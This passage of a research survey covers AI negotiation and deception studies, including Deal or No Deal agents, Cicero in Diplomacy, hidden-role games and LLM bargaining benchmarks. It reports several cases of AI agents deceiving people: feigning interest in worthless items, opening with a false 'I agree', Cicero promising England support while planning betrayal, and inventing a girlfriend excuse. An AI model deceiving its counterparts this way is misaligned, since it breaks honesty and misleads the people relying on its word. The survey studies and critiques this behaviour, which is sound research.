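Against people, the agent with both improvements averaged no better than the plain imitator. It took far more from each deal it closed, but it lost so many deals that the gain disappeared. It still outscored its human partners, which Lewis and colleagues present as a success, but mostly because those partners did worse than people had against the imitator. Against the imitation model, the same agent averaged 8.3 points and closed 94.4% of its negotiations. It often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked on the simulated partner but led people to walk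 away.

### Feigned interest and drifting language

Lewis and colleagues say their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. In their example, two hats are worth 5 points each to the agent, while four books and a ball are worth nothing to it. The agent opens by asking for everything except the ball. The person refuses, saying the ball won't give him anything, although it is worth 2 points to him. The agent then "concedes" the books and asks only for the hats, and the person accepts. The agent gets all 10 possible points and the person gets 6.

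They report many such cases but not how often they occurred, and the example has a simpler explanation. Asking for nearly everything is an ordinary way to open a negotiation, and an agent that had learned only this would have written the same first message. To show deception in the stricter sense, researchers would need to show that the agent asked for worthless items because of what the request would make its partner believe. The simulation step makes such deception possible. People were mostly honest in the training dialogues, so an agent that only imitated them would rarely write a deceptive message, but an agent that compares simulated outcomes will choose one whenever it has the best simulated outcome.

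The agents also misled people in a clumsier way, by opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end and met no further resistance. The agents apparently learned to use these words to get their offers accepted.

Training on reward can also change the language itself. The reward depends only on the final division, so nothing keeps the agents using English if other strings of words work better. When Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn at once, their language diverged from human language. They therefore froze one agent and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

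Lewis and colleagues measured the remaining drift with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word a person wrote. Perplexity rose from 5.47 after imitation to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, so the model had become slightly worse at predicting human messages. The researchers point out that this needn't mean worse English, because an agent that bargains harder than people do will also say different things.

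### Separating strategy from wording

He et al. found a more severe version of the problem on CraigslistBargain. When they trained a model that produced words directly, with reinforcement learning that rewarded good prices, three sentences came to make up 81.6% of its output. Two similar models, one rewarded for fair deals and the other for long conversations, used only three sentences each.

Their solution was to split the agent into three parts:

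1. A parser reduces each incoming message to a bare move. "How about 150?" becomes propose(150). It uses simple rules, such as treating the first price anyone mentions as a proposal.
2. A manager reads the sequence of moves and chooses the next one, for example counter(245).
3. A generator finds a sentence that a person used for the same kind of move in a similar context, and puts in the new price.

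Reinforcement learning now changes only the manager, which chooses from fewer than ten kinds of move and a limited set of prices. Training can make the agent greedier but can't damage its sentences, because people wrote them. Developers can also replace part of the manager with a rule. In one version, a learned model chose the kind of move, and a rule always set the price halfway between the two sides' latest offers.

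He and colleagues gave each negotiator a score of 1 for reaching their target, 0 for a sale at the midpoint between the buyer's target and the listed price, and −1 for no deal. Scores could go beyond this range. In the sale of the television, the midpoint was $233.50, so at $225 the buyer scored about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. Afterwards, people rated, from 1 to 5, how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

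Separating the choice of moves from the choice of words made the language more human. Among agents trained to get the best price, the one that chose moves scored 2.8 for human-likeness, compared with 1.7 for the one that chose words and 4.3 for real people. But the agent that chose moves compromised just as little. It averaged a score of 1 in the deals it closed, but it closed only 22% of its negotiations, compared with 91% for pairs of people. Counting every failure as −1, as the training did, its average against people works out at −0.56. The agent that followed a simple rule of splitting the difference did better than this agent, which had trained against a simulated person. It averaged only 0.23 in its deals but closed 75% of its negotiations, for an overall average of −0.08, and it scored 3.6 for human-likeness.

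He and colleagues give the same explanation as Lewis and colleagues. Their simulated partner had learned from conversations between people, and it usually gave in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed. A transcript contains only one person's reply to a particular message. People seldom repeat a single demand until the other side gives in, so the transcripts hold little evidence of how anyone would react to an agent that does. Collecting more dialogues of the same kind wouldn't fill this gap, so researchers have to test the new agent with people.

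Many later experiments still don't test agents against people. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) returned to Deal or No Deal with another way to separate strategy from wording, and measured negotiating strength against a simulated partner that was again trained by imitation. In *BEDA* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues have two language models negotiate in CaSiNo's campsite setting. Each model estimates the other's preferences and what the other believes about its own. The researchers report better deals than with competing methods, but the negotiations no longer involve people, whose participation made the original recordings valuable.

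### Lies marked by the people who told them

An analyst can check a claim about an item's value against the record, but not a claim about what a player intends to do. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) therefore asked players of Diplomacy to label their own messages and the ones they received. In this board game, seven powers fight over Europe. Players negotiate in private, write secret orders and reveal them all at once, and nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. The sender of each message marked whether it was a lie, and the recipient marked whether it seemed to be one. Together, the labels distinguish lies that worked from lies the recipient suspected, and also show when a recipient doubted a truthful message.

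*PU-Lie* (2025) counts 17,289 messages from 12 complete games in the collection, about 4.5% of them lies, even though the game is famous for betrayal. Some players lied about their own honesty, as when Italy assured another player that every message it had sent that game was true. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts the lies into categories and finds that lies about moves make up less than 1.7% of all messages, or under 300.

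Such low rates make lies hard for people and programs to detect. A program that labels every message true is right 95.5% of the time but detects no lies. One that caught 80% of the lies and wrongly flagged only 10% of the true messages would flag about 620 lies and 1,650 true messages. Nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, and a player who acted on them would soon lose their allies.

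Peskov and colleagues reported that their best classifier detected lies nearly as well as the human recipients did, but the recipients were poor at it themselves. The classifier used the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players. *PU-Lie* tries to make better use of the few marked lies by treating the remaining messages as a mixture of truths and unmarked lies, instead of assuming they are all true.

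The wording of a message often gives little evidence of whether it is a lie. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) reproduces a conversation in which France tells England that Germany has been urging a French attack on England. A language model's commentary labels this a lie meant to shift the blame, because France itself wanted to attack. England could check the story only with Germany, which would have its own reasons to deny it.

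The labels also miss some deception. Peskov and colleagues told players that lying means saying something they know is false in order to deceive. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an assessment of the Diplomacy-playing agent Cicero, notes that some top players deliberately deceive without ever saying anything untrue. It also separates lies from broken commitments. A player who promises support and later changes his mind has broken a commitment but may not have lied. If he then falsely claims that he mistyped the order, he has lied to cover it up. The 4.5% therefore measures lies that players admitted to, and the rate of deception is probably higher.

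### Hidden roles, recorded and synthetic

The record of a hidden-role game includes each player's role, so it shows who had a reason to lie without relying on the players to admit it. Stepputtis and colleagues (2023) collected 20 six-player games of Avalon, each with two evil players, and annotated the strategies that players used to persuade and deceive. Lai and colleagues (2023) assembled a similar resource for Werewolf, and *InMind* (2025) adds players' reasoning in Chinese games of Avalon. However, a player's role doesn't show whether a given sentence was a lie, because evil players say many true things and Merlin, who is good, has to hide what he knows.

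Twenty games are also very few for training a detector. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to produce 250 games. Each has three good players and two evil ones, without Merlin or other special roles, and one good player acts as the Investigator. A program first fixed the roles, votes and mission results. Each player except the Investigator then received a tactic, and a language model wrote a message to match that tactic. This reverses the usual order, in which people speak first and annotators then label what they said.

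The scheme arranges 37 tactics by how the speaker treats the truth and what the speaker wants. It covers most of the distinctions drawn earlier between lying, omission, misleading truths and error, with tactics such as "hard lying", "strategic omission", "truthful misdirection" and "honest mistake".

AVCORP pairs these labels with 1,000 traces of the Investigator's reasoning. After each round, the Investigator writes down the best case that each player is good, the best case that the player is evil, a level of suspicion, and what the player seems to believe. For strong suspects, it adds what the player wants the Investigator to believe, and why. For example, if a two-member mission fails and one member says it is too early to blame anyone, the Investigator might conclude that he wants the others to think the evidence is unclear so that they put off accusing him.

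By the end of the game, the traces correctly identify both evil players in 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The selection process might have raised this figure. For each round, another language model chose between two candidate traces. When both met all its criteria, which happened in 79.1% of cases, it was given the true roles and picked the trace closer to them. But two human annotators who didn't know the roles nearly always chose the same trace as the model, which suggests that the effect was small. A more serious concern is that the liars in these games may leave clues that human liars don't, because the models that wrote the dialogue were given the roles and instructions on how to deceive.

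Saad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. Their best version named exactly the two evil players in 18 games, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Stepputtis and colleagues' 20 human games, it named the right pair in 7, while the same model without this training did so in 4 or 8, depending on the prompt.

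Training on synthetic games improved the detector's round-by-round guesses on the human games, but not enough to make its final verdicts reliably better. Saad and colleagues score the round-by-round guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the guilty and accuses fewer of the innocent. The best trained version scored 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the untrained model given the same prompt.

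## AI agents playing against people

Lewis, He and their colleagues found that agents that beat simulated partners could do badly against people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta had to solve the same problem in Diplomacy. Their 2022 paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero and reported that it was the first agent to play the game at a human level, including free negotiation in English.

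Each power moves armies and fleets to capture supply centres. The map has 34, and a power wins by holding a majority of them. A unit can support another player's attack, so players spend much of their time asking for support and promising it.

### How Cicero wrote its messages

Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The language model learned from 40,408 online games containing nearly 13 million messages. A model trained only to imitate these messages would write what a typical player might say, whether or not it suited Cicero's next move. The researchers therefore trained the language model to write from an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. If Cicero is playing Italy and the intent is to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support, the model asks Austria for that support.

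Training required an intent for every old message, but the players hadn't recorded any. Their final orders were a poor substitute, because a player might have lied or changed plans after a later message. The researchers instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful. For each message, they gave this model the conversation up to that point, with an invented agreement added at the end, and used the orders it predicted as the message's intent. On a small test set, these intents scored 97% for agreement with the messages, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

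During a game, Cicero worked through five steps to write a message:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations.
2. It chose the orders for its own units that did best against those predictions.
3. For the player it was writing to, it considered only orders that player was likely to give, and picked the ones most useful to Cicero.
4. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit both sets of orders.
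5. Filters removed bad candidates, and Cicero sent one of the rest.

Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest plan at the end of the turn. The language model always received the orders Cicero currently planned to give, which was the main safeguard for its honesty. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages from 126 situations consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board state but not the planned orders.

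### Keeping the plan close to human play

An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself may develop habits that human allies can't work with. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this in Diplomacy without dialogue, where an agent that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several people.

Cicero's planner therefore assumed that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. In its model, a player chooses a policy π, a set of probabilities for its possible orders, to maximise

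u(π) − λD(π‖τ).

In this formula, u is the expected value of the policy π, and τ is the anchor, the probabilities predicted by a model that imitates human players. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes that departure. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best π gives each action a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected value. The planner repeats this calculation for all the players and averages the results until the predictions converge.

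Suppose England has agreed to a truce. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England will keep it and a 20% chance that it will attack, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than keeping the truce. The predicted chance of an attack rises to only 22% if λ is 1, but to 40% if λ is 0.1 and 65% if λ is 0.05.

Cicero handled other players' lies the same way, without trying to classify messages as true or false. A promise changed the anchor, because people often keep their promises, and the planner then allowed for what the player would gain by breaking it. In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and moved its own fleet away. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. If England demanded that France also abandon two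 territories, Cicero kept its armies on the coast, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

Cicero used a smaller λ to choose its own orders than to predict other players' orders, so its conversations influenced its predictions more than they restricted its own moves.

### What the filters removed

Cicero used sixteen classifiers to detect nonsense in its messages, and together they caught 83% of it in a test on 362 messages. In testing, a second filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's intent, but removed 24% of all messages to do so.

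The third filter was meant to keep Cicero's honesty from giving away its plans. If Cicero planned to attack Turkey, for example, a message to Turkey written from that intent might reveal the attack. The filter estimated how each candidate message would change the other players' orders, and dropped messages that made Cicero's planned move less valuable. In the terms used earlier, this allowed Cicero to mislead by omission but didn't require it to say anything false.

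### Forty games in an online league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

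The website had a general notice about AI research, but nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI agent. No message during the games indicated that anyone suspected it, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, so players might have recognised it more easily in slower games.

### The dispute over its honesty

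Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" in a game where dishonesty is common. Mike Lewis, a team member who had also led the Deal or No Deal study, said Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" another player. In an online question-and-answer session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said Cicero might choose a different move from one it had discussed but didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

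Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through the game transcripts and disagreed. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It discussed with Germany a move into the North Sea, promised to support England there, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. In a third, its servers failed for ten minutes, and it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

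Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero approached England only after planning the betrayal with Germany. A later blog post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, points out that every message might technically have matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, because its first message only asked Germany which of them should make the move. The post still rejects this as a defence, because a commitment to a plan that can change after every message is worth very little to the other player.

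Cicero's design allowed for this kind of broken promise. It had no step for warning a partner who was relying on an old plan, and the third filter would tend to remove such a warning because it would make the attack less likely to work. Some false messages had other causes. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its own plans because the filters missed errors by the language model. Intents also covered only moves in the game, so the safeguard didn't apply to statements about anything else, such as the claim about the girlfriend.

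Whether Cicero was deceptive therefore depends partly on the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies it as deceptive because the paper judges a system by what the system causes people to accept, whatever its developers intended. Under a definition that requires the speaker to believe its statement is false, a researcher would have to compare each message with Cicero's plan at the time, not just with its final orders. Park and colleagues' examples show that the safeguard failed to make Cicero reliable, but they don't show how often it broke promises or whether it did so more often than people.

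### Games against people who knew about Cicero

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* does report rates, from 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, 99 of 168 across all games. The researchers told the players beforehand that they would face a computer, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players entered their planned orders before each round of talk. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be.

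Cicero won 20 of the games. It would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win, so the result is strong but less lopsided than it looks. Its advantage varied greatly between powers. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people playing Austria, but the averages for Italy were 4.1 and 3.9.

The researchers used a program to compare promises with final orders. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as containing a commitment that Cicero broke, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. About half of the cases it flagged were wrong, and it missed three in ten real ones. It also looked back only one message and couldn't detect a broken promise of general alliance, so it could have missed the longer schemes that Park and colleagues describe. These figures provide no evidence that Cicero broke promises about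 specific moves more often than people did.

People were nevertheless more suspicious of Cicero, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were poor evidence of lying, because people caught only five of the 45 lies they admitted telling one another. People also lied more to Cicero, in 5.3% of messages (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. They could often tell which players were Cicero, and their accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game.

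Because players had entered their plans in advance, the researchers could also measure persuasion. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted the suggested move and it hadn't been in the original plan. People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, while Cicero persuaded them 10.9%. But people who suspect that an ally is a machine have a reason to ignore its advice, so the gap may have been smaller in the 2022 league, where players didn't know about Cicero.

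### How much the talking helped

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether Cicero won mainly through better moves, with its messages adding little. They ran 180 games in which Cicero filled all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote ordinary English in 60 games, could send only information about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the remaining 60.

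Information about moves was the best form of communication, but it added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers conclude that Cicero's success came from tactics.

This is good evidence that copies of Cicero gained little from talking to one another, but it doesn't show how much talking helped against people. A copy of Cicero can predict a silent copy's moves fairly well because they use the same planner. Human players might refuse to cooperate with a silent neighbour, or attack it first. Testing this would require games against people with Cicero's messages switched off or replaced.

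### Comparing language models with people

Cicero was a specialised program, but general-purpose language models can now also play Diplomacy with full negotiation, using a harness that Duffy, Paech and colleagues built in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Several recent studies indirectly compare such models with people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares their Diplomacy messages. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares games of Mafia, and *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compares games of Secret Hitler.

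| Study | Did people play against the AI? | Did they know? | How similar were the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhtin and colleagues | Yes, in a league | Not told | Same games and rules |
| *More Victories, Less Cooperation* | Yes, in arranged games | Told beforehand | Same games and rules, with several copies of Cicero in each |
| Li and colleagues | No | Does not apply | Same positions, but the models' messages didn't affect a game |
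| Kao and colleagues | No | Does not apply | Nearly the same rules, but different group sizes |
| Bauer | No | Does not apply | Same game, with expert human players |

The stakes differed in every case, since people had money, a ranking or their pride to lose and the models had nothing comparable.

#### Tactics in Diplomacy

Li and colleagues used a language model to label eight tactics in human players' messages, including discussing moves, reasoning, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24) and was 0.20 for building rapport. A classifier used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres and was correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple guess.

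Talkative players used more of every tactic, and players in strong positions may have more to negotiate about. To account for position, Li and colleagues compared players with the same number of supply centres, and eventual winners still used more tactics than losers. A strong position is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but good players may both talk more and choose better moves.

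The researchers then gave language models situations from the human games and had them write messages. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and further training on human messages brought their mix closer to people's. Nobody had to answer these messages or decide whether to trust them, so the comparison covers style and doesn't show whether models or people negotiate better.

#### Hiding in a game of Mafia

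Kao and colleagues had copies of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o play 35 ten-player games of Mafia, each with two mafiosi. The agents could choose when to speak, as in a group chat. GPT-4-Turbo then guessed which two players were mafiosi from transcripts that hid everyone's role. It did the same for 28 games among people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Transcript up to | At least one mafioso named, model games | At least one mafioso named, human games |
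|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All | 52% | 59% |

The detector also identified both mafiosi less often in the model games (8% of the time) than in the human games (13%). Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 52% and 59% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points even if the transcripts were independent, which they aren't, since each game contributes several. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The pattern also reverses on the fourth day, although there are too few games to draw much from that reversal. Group size also explains part of the difference. The human games had between 7 and 12 players and averaged slightly fewer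 than ten, which makes guessing easier. Random guesses would name at least one mafioso 38% of the time in the model games and 40% in the human games.

The conversations also differed greatly in length. Messages averaged 110 words in the model games and 6 in the human games, and the models sent nearly four times as many messages, for a total of roughly 29,500 words per game compared with 430. The detector may have had trouble finding useful clues in so much text, or short, careless human messages may have been easier to judge. The detector's input also included votes and accusations, so its accuracy depended on how well the other players had reasoned. A mafioso might look innocent because he lied well or because the villagers asked him poor questions.

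Putting people and models in the same games removes some of these differences. In an earlier experiment cited by Kao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did this in Werewolf and compared win rates. The players took turns to speak, which prevented the interruptions and rapid replies of an ordinary argument. Kao and colleagues suspect that taking turns helped the models.

#### Secret Hitler

Secret Hitler gives players more to explain than Mafia does. A liberal majority faces a secret team of fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round, the group elects two players to pass a policy. The pair draw policy cards at random and secretly discard some. Fascists who pass a fascist policy can therefore claim that they had no liberal card to play, and sometimes liberals truthfully say the same.

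Bauer found that language models did poorly at this. A simple rule-based program agreed with expert human players' votes 86.7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, agreed only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models also struggled by other measures, which matters because agreeing with experts isn't the same as playing well. As fascists, they made their team's position worse on average and often revealed secrets by accident. Their games were about 40% shorter than human games. Asking the models to reason before acting, or giving them a memory for notes, didn't help, and fascist win rates fell by as much as 23.2%.

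These findings seem to conflict with Kao and colleagues' claim that models hide better than people, but the two studies measured different things. A mafioso only needs to talk and vote like everyone else. A fascist in Secret Hitler must also help pass policies that the other players will see, then give an account of the hidden cards that stays plausible as more policies are passed. A model could write convincing messages and still fail at this. Bauer's human players were also experts, while Kao and colleagues used people recruited for small paid tasks.

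ParliamentBench, a 2026 benchmark, is built on Bauer's framework and measures. Hansteen Izora and Teuscher also compared language models with people in an earlier study of Secret Hitler. They reported that 85% of the agents' decisions took account of what at least two other players were thinking, but Bauer criticises the study for relying on partly anecdotal human data and mainly comparing win rates.

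## Negotiation between language models

Games against people are slow to arrange. Cicero, for example, took about eight weeks to play 40 league games. Researchers can have language models bargain with one another thousands of times without recruiting anyone. That produces too many transcripts to read, so researchers rely on scores that a program can compute, and the choice of score affects which model looks like the better negotiator.

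### What the scores measure

In the sale described earlier, the seller's limit was 60, the buyer's was 100 and the price was 75, so the buyer got 62.5% of the surplus. The deal gave the agents a joint gain of 40, stayed within both limits and raised each agent's deal rate, the proportion of its negotiations that end in agreement.

Scoring agents by deal rate alone rewards them for giving in. Suppose two buyers each negotiate ten purchases of an item worth 100 to them. One holds out for a price of 75 and closes eight deals, while the other pays 99 every time. The second buyer has the higher deal rate, 100% against 80%, but gains only 10 in total, while the first gains 200. The problem is worse when no price suits both sides, so Bergemann and colleagues treat a high deal rate as good only where a deal could benefit both parties.

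In a sale where only the price is open, every deal between 60 and 100 produces the same joint gain. This no longer holds when the buyer and seller also negotiate a second issue, such as delivery. Suppose delivery costs the seller 5 and is worth 15 to the buyer. At 82 with delivery, the buyer gains 33 and the seller 17. Both do better than at 75 without delivery, and their joint gain rises from 40 to 50. A benchmark would score the deal without delivery at 40/50, or 80% of the possible joint gain. To find the better deal, the buyer has to mention that it wants delivery, which also gives the seller a reason to charge more for it.

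### Early environments

Three environments from 2023 and 2024 introduced much of this scoring to language models. In LLM-Deliberation, by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, several parties with private scores for the possible outcomes negotiate over several issues, and in some versions one party tries to sabotage the deal. NegotiationArena, by Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, tested four models in several kinds of bargaining. LAMEN, by Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, used negotiations over several issues to study whether models could pursue a goal consistently.

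The early results were mixed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) credits LLM-Deliberation with showing that models of GPT-4's generation could negotiate without special training, even when the game changed. In Bergemann and colleagues' summary, NegotiationArena's models bargained in much the same way whatever the context, and LAMEN's models often accepted offers that were plainly worse than an alternative.

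In a later reproduction of LLM-Deliberation, results depended on the model and the framework's configuration, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare, as Albayaydh and Zhao point out. The choice of model also made a large difference in their own sealed-bid auctions, where the winner paid the second-highest bid. In this kind of auction, an agent can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials, and the other in only one.

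One bargaining experiment shows how the software that reads transcripts can distort a result. Both models reached a deal in all 30 negotiations when they had to follow a formal protocol. In free conversation, one of them seemed to fail much more often, but an audit showed that the software had missed some agreements. The model's corrected success rate was about 97%.

### High openings and warm manners

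Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem with the formal commands described earlier. They tested five models from 2025, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other model and against a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the items but not for the other 200.

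| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Share × deal rate as buyer | Share × deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and had the highest deal rates, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, giving up an average of 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round. At these averages, a seller with a limit of 60 would ask for about 182, then 115, then 85. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

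Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination. A seller that starts with a high price and lowers it in steps can find out how much each buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 67.7% against a copy of itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the shortest negotiations. As one would expect, it got the smallest share of the surplus. Despite its concessions, it also had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%, apparently because it walked away more often.

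Five models are too few to show that opening high causes better results. The four sellers other than o3 all opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times their limits, yet their shares ranged from 49.6% to 72.6%. The case for high openings therefore depends mostly on o3, which may have been better at judging its counterpart. The instructions also advised every agent to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model used that advice.

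*Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition run from MIT that compared negotiation styles. People wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents, which tended to express gratitude, use positive language and ask questions, did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share, but dominance was associated with longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

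These findings are compatible with o3's success, because Bergemann and colleagues measure style by the offers, such as how high a seller opens and how fast it lowers its price, and not by the tone of the messages. An agent can ask for three times its limit and still write charming messages.

### Creating value and claiming it

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tests joint gain with cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. In one case, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. Each has a private payoff for every term, and they have at most six rounds to reach a deal.

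The researchers narrowed 326 models down to 13, partly by dropping any that made a deal in a case where none was possible. In that case, the buyer insists on full freedom to use a site and the seller insists on preserving its current use, so no price can satisfy both.

Each remaining model negotiated the job offer with a copy of itself 20 times, and 23 pairs of students did the same exercise. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with an added program that made the model track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round.

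| Negotiators | Joint gain, as a share of the maximum | With the added program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The program helped weaker models most, and with it no model did significantly worse than the students. But these averages cover only negotiations with a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 20 verified agreements without the program and 12 with it. If the missing eight counted as zero, its average with the program would be about 0.52, well below its 0.754 without the program. That estimate would be too low if some of those eight pairs did agree but recorded the terms inconsistently. Still, either joint gain or deal rate can mislead when reported alone.

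To see which models claimed the most for themselves, Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate with one another and estimated a skill rating, θ, for each. The expected share of the joint gain for model A against model B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = θ_A − θ_B + role effect + speaking-order effect.

In a case where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job, GPT-5, the best model, was rated 0.46 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the other effects cancel out, GPT-5 should take about 61% of the surplus. The role effect was about as large, at 0.48, so two equally skilled models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 in favour of one role. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage.

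The ratings also show that skill at haggling differs from skill at more complex deals. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked eleventh of 13 at haggling but had the highest rating in the cases with several issues, although its lead was too small to be certain. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, it produced less joint gain than the students did. It was apparently better at getting a large share of a deal than at finding the best deal for both sides.

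Good results didn't always require good arithmetic either. Grok-3 had the third-highest rating in the cases with several issues, yet it calculated the value of a deal correctly only 15% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate with GPT-5. In 68 negotiations over the price of a small property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. The students were always the sellers, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers balanced the roles in 40 negotiations over a job offer, where the students took 53.8% and GPT-5, with the added program, took 46.2%. That difference could easily be due to chance.

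### Bluffing with hidden offers

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) studies bluffing with money, rather than with words as when a seller invents another customer. The benchmark adapts a card game in which four players collect animals, and the agents can't send each other messages.

On each turn, a player either auctions a new animal card or challenges an opponent who owns an animal of the same kind. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a cow, and Ana places three money cards face down. The cards could be worth 150 or nothing, because each player starts with two cards worth zero. Ben can take the money unseen and hand over his cow, or he can make a hidden counter-offer. If he counters, they swap the money, and whoever offered more wins the other's cow. If Ana is bluffing with three zeros, she gets the cow only if Ben accepts, since even a counter-offer of 10 would beat hers.

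Only complete sets of four animals count at the end. A player's score is the total value of its sets multiplied by the number of sets. Sheep, goats and pigs are worth 250, 350 and 650, so completing all three scores 1,250 × 3 = 3,750. Completing the two most valuable sets, horses and cows, scores only 1,800 × 2 = 3,600. A player therefore has to judge what a card is worth to each opponent as well as to itself.

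Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs. Gemini 3 Flash came first, winning 72.9% of its games in the main ranking. One of the programs, TrackerAgent, came second, ahead of the other six models. It remembers every card it has seen and estimates how much money each player has. It also never accepted a hidden offer, which made it a poor target for bluffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted 51.1% of the offers it received and finished last.

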